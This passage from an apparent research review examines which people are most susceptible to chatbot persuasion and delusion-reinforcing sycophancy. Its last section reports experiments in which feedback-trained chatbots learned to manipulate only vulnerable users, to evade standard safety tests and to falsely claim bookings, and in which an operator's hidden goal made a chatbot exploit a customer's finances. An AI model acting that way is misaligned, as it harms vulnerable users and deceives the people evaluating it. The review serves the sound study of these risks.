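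A trust questionnaire may also fail to identify the most susceptible users for another reason. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned after each conversation whether the advisor had been right. Those whose advisor had been wrong four times in a row rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still adopted its answer to the last question, which they felt unsure about. Evidently, people can follow a chatbot they distrust when they have no better idea of their own.

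### Thinking style and intelligence

The result for need for cognition is surprising because people who enjoy effortful thinking should examine arguments more closely, and Carrillo and colleagues introduce the trait as a reason to expect more scrutiny. Among the students tested by Jones and colleagues, those with a higher need for cognition were indeed harder to persuade. Of the ten traits measured by the study's questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, need for cognition was the only one whose link with changes in confidence remained statistically significant after correction for testing all ten. Its link with switching answers fell just short of significance after correction. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the whole questionnaire gave in about 4 percentage points more often, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent within each experiment.

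The two findings on need for cognition may both be right. Psychologists who study persuasion usually expect careful thinkers to resist weak arguments and accept strong ones, so the direction of the effect could depend on what the chatbots said. The studies also measured persuasion differently. Someone who enjoys thinking may find a discussion of climate change rewarding and say it changed their views, even if they still hold the same position. The students had to choose between two answers, so feeling that they had learned something did not count as persuasion. The difference in measures seems the more likely explanation, because the Italians' conviction changed so little.

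Tamura and colleagues measured thinking ability, rather than enjoyment of thinking, with a full intelligence test. In the footbridge dilemma, a person whose IQ was 15 points lower had roughly two and a half times the odds of reversing their judgement. In the switch dilemma, IQ made no reliable difference. When the researchers analysed the age groups separately, they found the link only among older participants.

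This finding is somewhat unexpected, because the average IQ in the study was about 117 and Gudjonsson found no link between intelligence and suggestibility among people of average or higher intelligence. The link in the footbridge dilemma may also have little to do with ChatGPT. People who struggle with a dilemma may give less consistent answers whatever they read in between, and the study had no comparison group that judged the dilemma twice without seeing a counterargument.

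In a study by Jones and colleagues, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more confident and more accurate on those questions, but they seemed no harder to talk out of their answers.

### Older age

In the switch dilemma, 39% of the older participants and 23% of the students reversed their judgement; in the footbridge dilemma, 41% and 32% did. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After adjustment for IQ, confidence and other characteristics, older people had 4.6 times the students' odds of a reversal in the switch dilemma, but with a wide confidence interval (1.4 to 15.5). In the footbridge dilemma, they had 1.2 times the odds, which is not a reliable difference.

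Age may not be the cause even where the groups differ. Only nine of the 74 older people had ever used a language model, compared with 47 of the 56 students, so there are very few people who could help separate the effect of age from that of unfamiliarity. Tamura and colleagues also point out that most participants approved of pulling the switch, so ChatGPT usually argued against sacrificing one person for the greater good. Older people tend to give more weight to moral rules against such sacrifices, so the argument may have fit their existing views better.

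Other studies found little evidence that older people are easier to influence. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, a language model shifted people's opinions without being instructed to persuade them, and the shifts did not differ significantly by age or gender. Age was not an important predictor of reported opinion change in the Italian study, and it had no reliable effect on false memories after the robbery video. The study of genetically modified food provides almost no evidence about older people, because only 8% of its participants were 45 or older.

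### Experience with AI and starting opinions

Xi and colleagues found that attitudes to genetically modified food improved less among people with more experience of AI or more trust in science. But among the 556 participants who saw the food as risky, attitudes improved more in those who knew more about how AI works. The paper's abstract states that trust in science also weakened the improvement in this group, but the results show no reliable effect of trust.

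In every analysis Xi and colleagues ran, AI experience, AI knowledge and trust in science each had opposite relationships with starting attitude and with change. For each additional point of AI experience, people started 0.50 points more favourable and gained 0.25 points less. Among sceptics, those with more knowledge of AI started 0.52 points lower per point of knowledge and gained 0.17 points more. Xi and colleagues suggest that experienced users gained less because they had seen more of AI's mistakes, and that people who trust science gained less because they were already favourable and had less room to improve. Room to improve could explain most of the pattern, including the results for experience.

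People who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise. Some of them also scored unusually low by chance and would score higher the second time even without a conversation. Because everyone in this study talked with the chatbot, there is no way to separate these effects from a real difference in susceptibility.

Starting opinions also matter in studies with control groups. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect averaged 15 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position and 9 points overall. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared a debunking chatbot with one that discussed an unrelated topic. In two experiments, one on theories about Donald Trump and one on theories about the assassination of Charlie Kirk, the debunking chatbot reduced belief by about 7 points on a 100-point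 scale. The effect did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. In the Kirk experiment, belief fell about 3 points further among people who began 20 points more convinced. The Trump experiment did not show this pattern, but the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance.

A strong belief doesn't always make a large change more likely. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on an analysis of transcripts from an earlier debunking experiment and report that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a conspiracy theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." The average reduction in belief among strong believers may therefore combine large changes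 in some people with none in others.

Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers should ask people what they think a chatbot is and whose interests it serves before measuring its influence. This seems a good idea, since the person who wrote about sunshine and rainbows might have scored high on general trust in AI and still objected that this chatbot described the world too favourably. But transcripts alone can't show what caused the resistance, because people who have already decided not to change their minds may look for a reason to criticise the chatbot.

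### Why the results conflict

The table summarises these findings. "More change" means that people with more of the characteristic changed more, or said they did.

| Characteristic | More change | Less change | No clear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Carrillo and colleagues | | Tamura and colleagues |
| Agreeableness, extraversion | Carrillo and colleagues | | |
| Need for cognition | Carrillo and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | |
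| Higher IQ | | Tamura and colleagues (footbridge) | Tamura and colleagues (switch) |
| Older age | Tamura and colleagues (switch) | | Tamura and colleagues (footbridge); *The AI's Poker Face* |
| Experience with AI | | Xi and colleagues | Tamura and colleagues |
| Knowledge of AI | Xi and colleagues (sceptics) | | Xi and colleagues (everyone) |
| Trust in science | | Xi and colleagues (everyone) | Xi and colleagues (sceptics) |
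| Expertise in the subject | | | Jones and colleagues |
| Confidence in one's own answer | | Jones and colleagues; Tamura and colleagues (switch) | Tamura and colleagues (footbridge) |

Confidence in one's own answer is the most consistent predictor of a change of opinion, though it is closer to a temporary state than a lasting trait. In the footbridge dilemma, confidence was related to opinion change in the same direction as in the switch dilemma, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. People who found either dilemma harder were also more likely to reverse their judgement.

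The Italian participants reported how much their opinions had changed, while the other studies compared answers from before and after the conversation. The conversations also differed. In the experiments with students, the chatbots had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The Italian participants began by explaining their own views and saw suggested replies that challenged the chatbot, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" An agreeable person might give way in the student experiments but simply have a pleasant discussion in the Italian study.

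The topic may also matter, since people who defer to a chatbot about physics may resist it on morality or food. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study of deceptive AI arguments whose effects depended on how the argument related to a person's existing view, how much they knew about the topic and how involved they were in it. But researchers can easily mistake chance for a difference between topics. In the two trolley dilemmas, IQ predicted reversal when the choice was whether to push someone off a bridge, and age predicted it when the choice was whether to pull a switch, even though the people and the kind of argument were the same. Neither predictor's effect differs significantly between the dilemmas if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so it is too early to conclude that different traits matter in each.

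### How many people a study needs

Many of these studies are too small to compare a chatbot's effect on different kinds of people. Suppose researchers assign half of *N* people to a persuasive chatbot and half to a control group, and half of each group scores high on some trait. Let σ be the standard deviation of opinions within each of the four resulting groups.

The main effect is the average opinion of the *N*/2 people who used the chatbot minus the average of the *N*/2 who did not. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

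√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

To find out whether the trait is a moderator, the researchers have to calculate the chatbot's effect among high scorers, calculate it again among low scorers and subtract one from the other. This difference is called an interaction. It depends on four averages, each from only *N*/4 people, so its standard error is:

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The standard error of the estimated interaction is twice that of the main effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, researchers need four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, the standard error has to be halved again, which quadruples the sample again to 16 times the original.

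For example, a chatbot might move people who score high on a trait by 12.5 points and people who score low by 7.5. The average effect (the main effect) is then 10 points, and the difference between the groups (the interaction) is 5. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the main effect, but about 3,100 for the interaction. A balanced study as large as Hackenburg and colleagues' could detect a difference of about 1 point in how far the chatbot moves high and low scorers.

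Researchers can use a smaller sample if they analyze each person's exact score instead of dividing people into high and low scorers. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect changes steadily with the score, researchers need about 10 times the original sample rather than 16. But questionnaires are imprecise, and a reliability of 0.7 (measured by Cronbach's alpha) would raise the figure to about 15. Carrillo and colleagues measured five personality traits with ten questions in total, so some of their scores may be less reliable than that.

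Without a control group, researchers can answer only the easier question of whether a trait correlates with reported change. With 770 people, they have a good chance of detecting a correlation of only 0.1, but they can't tell whether the trait affects responses to chatbots in particular or responses to anything. Tamura and colleagues calculated that their study could reliably detect only large differences, with odds about three and a half times as high in one group as in another.

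Small studies can also exaggerate effects, because a modest effect reaches significance in a small sample mainly when chance has inflated it. Testing many traits adds false positives, since about one in 20 irrelevant traits will appear significant at the usual threshold. The results for IQ and age in the trolley dilemmas should therefore be treated as tentative until a larger study replicates them.

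*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether features of the experiments, such as the model, the topic and the type of conversation, moderated the results. Most showed no reliable effect on their own, which the researchers attributed to the small number of studies. Findings about personal traits are even harder to combine, because many studies don't measure traits and the rest use different questionnaires.

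### Moved by the truth or by falsehoods

A trait that reliably predicted opinion change would not by itself identify the people who need protection. In the study of genetically modified food, 88% of the chatbot's factual claims could be traced to credible sources, so the participants who changed most were mainly responding to accurate information. The debunking chatbot moved people away from conspiracy theories. The trolley dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and Tamura and colleagues say a reversal could be either a sensible reconsideration or undue influence.

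A trait could affect how easily people are persuaded without affecting how well they tell true claims from false ones, or the reverse. To separate these effects, researchers need to measure how far each person's opinion moves when a chatbot argues for something true and when it argues for something false. Someone who moves a long way in both cases is easy to persuade, while someone who moves further toward true claims is good at telling them from false ones.

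Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. In 677 conversations where a chatbot disagreed with the participant, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The size of this difference depended on how confident people were. There was practically no difference at 50% confidence. At 90% confidence, the researchers' model predicts that the chatbot would persuade 60% of people who started out right and 77% of those who started out wrong.

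Confidence therefore gave people some protection against false claims while making them only slightly more resistant to true ones. Relying on it is still risky, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. True claims were more persuasive than false ones in conversations, but not when the chatbot simply stated an answer, perhaps because people then had no argument to check for mistakes.

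Need for cognition remains hard to interpret because the analysis by Jones and colleagues did not test whether people who enjoy thinking resisted false claims more than true ones, though it did adjust for whether the chatbot was right. These people might have been better at finding errors, or just more stubborn.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a design that could show which traits predict a change of opinion. In each of its four studies, people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against it. With enough participants, the researchers could test whether a trait makes people easier to persuade in both directions or mainly toward the conspiracy theory. People who heard the case for the theory later received a correction and rated their belief again,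 so the data could also show which people keep a false belief after learning why it is wrong.

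## Distress, isolation, mental illness and youth

Most of the experiments on opinion change gave volunteers one conversation on a topic the researchers chose, whereas the users who most worry psychiatrists talk to a chatbot for weeks or months about a belief of their own. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations left someone convinced of something outlandish, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Reports link the most serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

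### How a belief can grow in conversation

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, July 2025) proposed an explanation. A *folie à deux* is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues are plotting against him. A sycophantic chatbot replies that his suspicion makes sense. He becomes surer, and his next message is more definite. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, which is now largely about a plot, so its next reply supports his suspicion more strongly.

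Dohnány and colleagues argue that anyone could enter a feedback loop in which they and a chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs, but that mental illness and isolation raise the risk. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and then see less of the people who would question their beliefs. The researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which one language model played both the chatbot and a user with some degree of paranoia. Paranoia in the simulated user increased paranoia in the chatbot, and vice versa. But no real users took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result mainly shows that such a loop is possible.

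*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* uses a mathematical model to argue that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational person. For example, suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbour is spying on her, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. She should then double her odds each time it agrees, so after five agreements they rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement is not evidence and the probability should still be 10%.

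Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, examined whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's delusional statements in real conversations. They used a language model to mark every message that endorsed a delusion among 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. Delusional messages from the chatbot helped predict delusional messages from the user, even after the researchers accounted for the user's own earlier messages. The user's messages had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long.

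The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, and raised the odds for the user's next message by about half. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion may therefore keep discussing it even when the user starts to doubt it.

These predictions do not prove cause, since an illness that was getting worse anyway could produce the same sequence. The marking may also exaggerate the link, because the language model saw the three preceding messages when it marked each one. A delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to mark the user's next message as delusional.

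Mehta and colleagues also report that chatbots' influence on users varied much less from person to person than users' influence on chatbots. But the chatbots' influence was also much smaller on average, and relative to that average it varied slightly more (a standard deviation of 50% of the average, against 42%). A user one standard deviation above the average was influenced about three times as strongly as a user one standard deviation below it, so the smaller variation doesn't show that individual differences matter little. This estimate comes from only 19 people, all of whom had become delusional, so it can't explain why most heavy users don't become delusional.

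*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conversations in more detail. It reports sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, but gives the share as over 70% in one place and over 80% in another. Its definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots do in many harmless conversations. Without logs from users who stayed well, we can't tell how unusual these chatbots were.

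### What case reports can and cannot show

Doctors who publish a case can often read the chat log, so they know what the chatbot wrote and when. They rarely know what would have happened without it. Four cases show the difficulty:

- PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a 26-year-old woman who developed a delusion about resurrection. She worked in medicine, understood how AI works and had never had psychosis, but she took prescribed stimulants and had a family history of mental illness.
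- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over three months that she had supernatural powers. By the time she reached hospital, she had also gone a week without sleep and had a fever.
- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. His chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.
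- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report on a 19-year-old man who began to spend most evenings with an AI chatbot after doctors had diagnosed his psychosis.

In the first three cases, drugs, illness or lack of sleep could have caused the psychosis. In the fourth, the chatbot can't have started the psychosis, though it may have hindered his recovery. Case reports are good evidence that chatbots elaborate delusions, and they suggest mechanisms researchers can test, but they don't establish that a chatbot made someone ill. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis.

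Larger collections of cases are only slightly more informative. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners or others close to the user. An earlier mental illness was mentioned in 32.4% of the accounts and an earlier psychosis in 5.9%. Volunteers wrote the accounts and may not have noticed or mentioned an earlier illness, so these figures don't establish that most of the people were healthy before.

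Hospital records depend less on who volunteers. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (PsyPost) and found 38, or 0.07%, for whom a chatbot may have been harmful (Moore and colleagues). One of the researchers told Neuroscience News that the true number is probably far higher, because staff don't always ask about chatbots or record the answer.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records at an American medical centre. In 61% of the cases they found, the patient was having a first episode of psychosis, as Dolan (2026) reports in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*. This could mean that people are most susceptible early in an illness, when they don't yet recognise its symptoms. But we would need to know what share of the centre's other chatbot users with psychosis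 were having a first episode. If it were also 61%, first-episode patients would be at no special risk.

Age makes the comparison even harder. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at about that age, so many young people will be using a chatbot when they first become ill, even if chatbots have no effect on psychosis.

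### Vulnerability in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, started from ordinary use instead of known cases. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version rated the others from "none" to "severe" on several scales. One scale was the potential for distorted beliefs, which was severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a delusion. Four others described the user:

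- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, isolation or a major upheaval
- treating the AI as an authority whose judgement is better than one's own
- emotional attachment to the AI
- dependence on the AI to get through the day.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe vulnerability was the most common of the four risk factors, at about 1 conversation in 300. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief, such as thanking the chatbot for opening their eyes or confronting a supposed conspirator.

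The details fit the feedback-loop account fairly well. Claude validated users' existing beliefs more often than it made things up, and in most conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, the distortion grew over time. Users seldom checked the claims against reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with signs of actual belief distortion received more approval than average. Training on such ratings could therefore strengthen the behaviour that misleads people.

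All four risk factors were associated with more distortion. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, treating the AI as an authority and being attached to it, rather than vulnerability, had the strongest links with signs that a user had adopted a false belief or done something they regretted. This is plausible, because a distressed person who uses a chatbot to find a therapist's phone number may be safer than a calm person who asks it to decide whether they should leave their marriage.

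But the measures overlap. A user who writes "you know better than me" is expressing deference in words, and the rating model also relied largely on words to judge whether a belief had changed. A more reserved user could be just as deferential and misled without showing it. The same model rated both the user and the chatbot, so a dramatic conversation might have received high ratings on every scale. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but with only four levels, two people choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

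The direction of cause is also uncertain. Vulnerable people may ask for reassurance more often, or a distorted belief may cause the distress.

Finally, the study counted conversations, not people. A figure of 1 in 300 could therefore reflect a lasting trait, if one user in 300 is severely vulnerable in every conversation, or a passing state, if every user is severely vulnerable in one conversation out of 300.

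### Companies' estimates of affected users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI instead counts users and gives estimates for those who use ChatGPT in a given week. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues cite.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
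| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The numbers don't count diagnoses or show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, which are also common among people who never use it. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can alter the estimates a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would make up about 0.05% of users, which is most of the figure for psychosis and mania.

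A weekly figure is also a poor guide to the share of users affected over a longer period. The share showing signs of suicidal planning over a year would be between 0.15%, if the same people showed them every week, and nearly 8%, if they were different people each week. Knowing the actual share would reveal a good deal about how long vulnerability lasts.

### Trials of companion chatbots

Only an experiment can separate the effect of a chatbot from the reasons people turn to it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to talk with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships.

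The researchers then divided the 78 Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on their mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The more vulnerable group did not report greater social effects (*p* = 0.40, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time).

With groups of this size, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true Cohen's d was about 0.65 or more. If d was 0.3, the chance was about 25%. The result is therefore some evidence against a large difference but very little evidence for or against a modest one.

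The Replika study does not contradict the one by Sharma and colleagues. Its measure would have missed some important differences. Participants rated Replika's effect on their social lives from very harmful to very helpful, and the researchers compared how far the ratings were from neutral, so a vulnerable user whom Replika harmed would get the same score as a resilient user whom it helped equally. The study also didn't test whether Replika changed anyone's beliefs. And its vulnerable group was the worse-off 40% of a sample of paid volunteers, whereas Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in only 0.3% of conversations.

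In the trial, people who said on the first day that they wanted company or support "right now" tended to see Replika as more humanlike over the following weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness had almost no correlation with seeing Replika as humanlike (0.03). Those who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. Part of that link may come from how people answer questionnaires, because it also appeared, more weakly, among participants who played word games instead.

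Longer and heavier use seems more harmful. Guingrich and Graziano describe a four-week study by Fang and colleagues in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT every day. Those who spent more time on it ended up slightly lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, which may have distorted the result, although the researchers adjusted for this.

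In both studies, people chose how much to use the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, so loneliness may lead people to use the chatbot more, and heavier use may then make them lonelier. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness, and another study in which continued use deepened people's disconnection from others.

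Averages may also hide a small group who fare badly. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to dependent users, cites several studies in which emotional dependence grew in a subgroup. To find out who is in this subgroup, researchers could recruit many isolated people and randomly vary how much a chatbot encourages a relationship. Varying this is feasible, since *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted it inside a language model and ran experiments with more than 1,500 people.

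### Teenagers and people with intellectual disabilities

Some teenagers use chatbots for emotional support. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 13% of American teenagers said they did, and Aquilina cites one of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support. Some of these conversations have ended very badly, as in the 13-year-old's case and the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, aged 16, who had used ChatGPT. Character.AI has since announced an end to open-ended role-play for under-18s.

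Surveys measure how many teenagers use chatbots, not how strongly chatbots influence them. The Replika trial recruited only adults, and the few people in the delusion study who gave their age were between 30 and 55. None of the studies in this section compares teenagers and adults who talked with the same chatbot. The claim that teenagers are easier to influence therefore depends mainly on research with human questioners, in which teenagers change more answers than adults when criticized and confess more readily.

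That research may not apply directly to chatbots. A teenager's tendency to back down may matter less with a sycophantic chatbot, which rarely criticises. Adolescents' preference for immediate rewards might matter more, because a companion that is always available and approving provides plenty of them. An experiment could test this by having a chatbot make the same harmless false claim to teenagers and adults while either flattering them or disputing their answers.

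The chat-log studies, surveys and trials described here also give no separate results for people with intellectual disabilities, so researchers can only infer their risk from police interviews and suggestibility tests. People in this group may find it harder to notice when a fluent answer is wrong. But a chatbot can explain something in simpler words as many times as they ask, which a hurried official might not do. Only a direct comparison would show which matters more. The companies' estimates do not measure this group's risk either, because a person with an intellectual disability who is calm and content would show none of the signs that OpenAI looks for.

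### Conversations that lower a user's mood

Some users are already distressed when they start talking to a chatbot, but the conversation can also make users feel worse. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues had 360 people talk with a chatbot about giving to charity, randomly assigning each to one of eight versions. The versions differed in whether their language was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot felt worse afterwards and cared less about the cause. They also found the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent, yet they tended to donate more.

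Because the researchers assigned the language at random, the study is good evidence that a chatbot's tone can lower a user's mood, but much weaker evidence that low mood makes people easier to influence. Genç and colleagues suggest that negative emotions increased compliance, but pessimistic language might also have made the need for donations seem more urgent. They had predicted the opposite, that optimistic chatbots would raise more money, and the eight combined personalities made no reliable difference to donations.

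The pattern is also a little puzzling, because people who trusted the chatbot more gave more, and pessimism reduced trust. Something else must have outweighed the loss of trust, unless the increase in donations was due to chance. A follow-up could lower some people's mood another way, such as with a sad film, before everyone talked with the same chatbot. If the sad group still gave more, mood would be the more likely explanation.

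Longer conversations may create vulnerability in other ways. After one week and after two, but not after three, Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial wanted company and support more than the people who played word games. Of the 185 accounts of harm, 15.7% mentioned lost sleep and 13.0% mentioned compulsive use. Lost sleep can be an early symptom of mania, but it can also result from talking with a chatbot all night, and may then make the user less able to judge what the chatbot says.

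### How far state outweighs trait

Several findings suggest that a user's current state matters more than lasting traits. How much people wanted company at the time predicted how they saw Replika, while general loneliness did not. Some of the psychotic episodes followed drug use, fever or sleeplessness, and most of the accounts of harm mentioned no earlier mental illness.

But the line between the two is not entirely clear. People's wish for company on the first day predicted how humanlike they found Replika about as well after three weeks as after one (correlations of 0.38 and 0.34). A feeling that passed within a day would probably not do this, unless people's first impressions of the chatbot stuck. Treating a chatbot as an authority and becoming attached to it differ from both, because they can develop over weeks of use and may apply to one chatbot and not another.

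Traits probably also affect who gets into a dangerous state. The head of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine says psychosis often starts when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, affects someone with an underlying vulnerability. If two people lost the same amount of sleep using the same chatbot, only the one with a family history of psychosis might become ill.

On this evidence, a user's current condition and relationship with the chatbot probably predict whether a particular conversation is risky better than a diagnosis or personality score does. A diagnosis may still help predict who is likely to have risky conversations. Researchers can't yet say how much more the user's current condition matters, because that would require measuring the same users' susceptibility many times.

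With such data, researchers could divide the variation into differences between people's long-term averages and each person's ups and downs around their own average. The share due to lasting differences would be:

variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Suppose the variance in susceptibility between people were 4 and the week-to-week variance within each person were 12. Lasting differences between people would then account for a quarter of the total. Even a perfect questionnaire about long-term traits, completed when users opened their accounts, would leave the other three-quarters unexplained.

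## How chatbots come to treat vulnerable users differently

Users often reveal their vulnerabilities to a chatbot without being asked, for example by mentioning that they haven't slept, that money is short or that nobody else listens to them. A chatbot may come to exploit such details even if nobody tells it to single out vulnerable people. This can happen because its developers trained it on the approval of users who reward bad advice, or because its operator gave it a goal that conflicts with the user's interests.

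### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paid raters' judgements. Companies have good reason to use these ratings because they are free and reflect user satisfaction. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, then used the retrained chatbot for the next batch.

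In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. When every user approved of encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful replies. Background notes given to the chatbot implied that these users were gullible or relied on it too much, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still advising everyone else properly.

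Suppose, for simplicity, that gameable users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice. A chatbot that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, and one that always gives encouragement pleases 2%. To please everyone, a chatbot has to tell the two groups apart, which it can learn to do by trial and error during training. Its replies vary at random, so it occasionally encourages a gameable user and gets a thumbs-up, which makes it more likely to give encouragement when it sees similar background notes. When it encourages other users, it gets a thumbs-down.

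Williams and colleagues got the same result when the notes did not call gameable users gullible, so any detail that reliably distinguishes the groups is presumably enough. The vulnerability in this experiment was a lasting trait, but a chatbot could probably learn to respond the same way to a passing state such as distress if that state affected the ratings.

### Why average tests miss it

Developers often test a chatbot by giving it a standard set of prompts and averaging its scores. If 2% of users are gameable, and a chatbot misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, 98% of its conversations will look fine. The average score may not change if the test prompts lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than before the training.

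The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it did improve scores on the standard tests. Developers who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot had become safer.

Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, except in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool kept failing. There, the chatbot stopped lying that it had booked the trip, but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. The chatbot's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning sign, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

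The experiment used simulated users, whose notes separated the groups more neatly than real conversations would. Real ratings are also noisier, which could hide a pattern that affects so few people. Severe vulnerability appeared in only about one in 300 of the Claude conversations described earlier, although Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the fraction of gameable users shrank. In the research on Claude, some real users did seem to reward replies that misled them. The mechanism is therefore credible, but the experiment can't show how often it operates in commercial chatbots.

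Training on user approval also made larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave harmfully. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* that a small share of bad data can make a model dishonest, including an assistant that trains itself on user feedback. Tests that average results across users should catch dishonesty toward everyone more easily than harm to a small group. Paid raters can also reward bad answers, but Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about individual raters, so it can't learn to target the most gullible.

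### An operator's hidden goal

An operator can make a chatbot treat vulnerable users differently through instructions, without any training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who is very short of money and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When the operator gave the chatbot no goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. When the operator told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the smaller amount.

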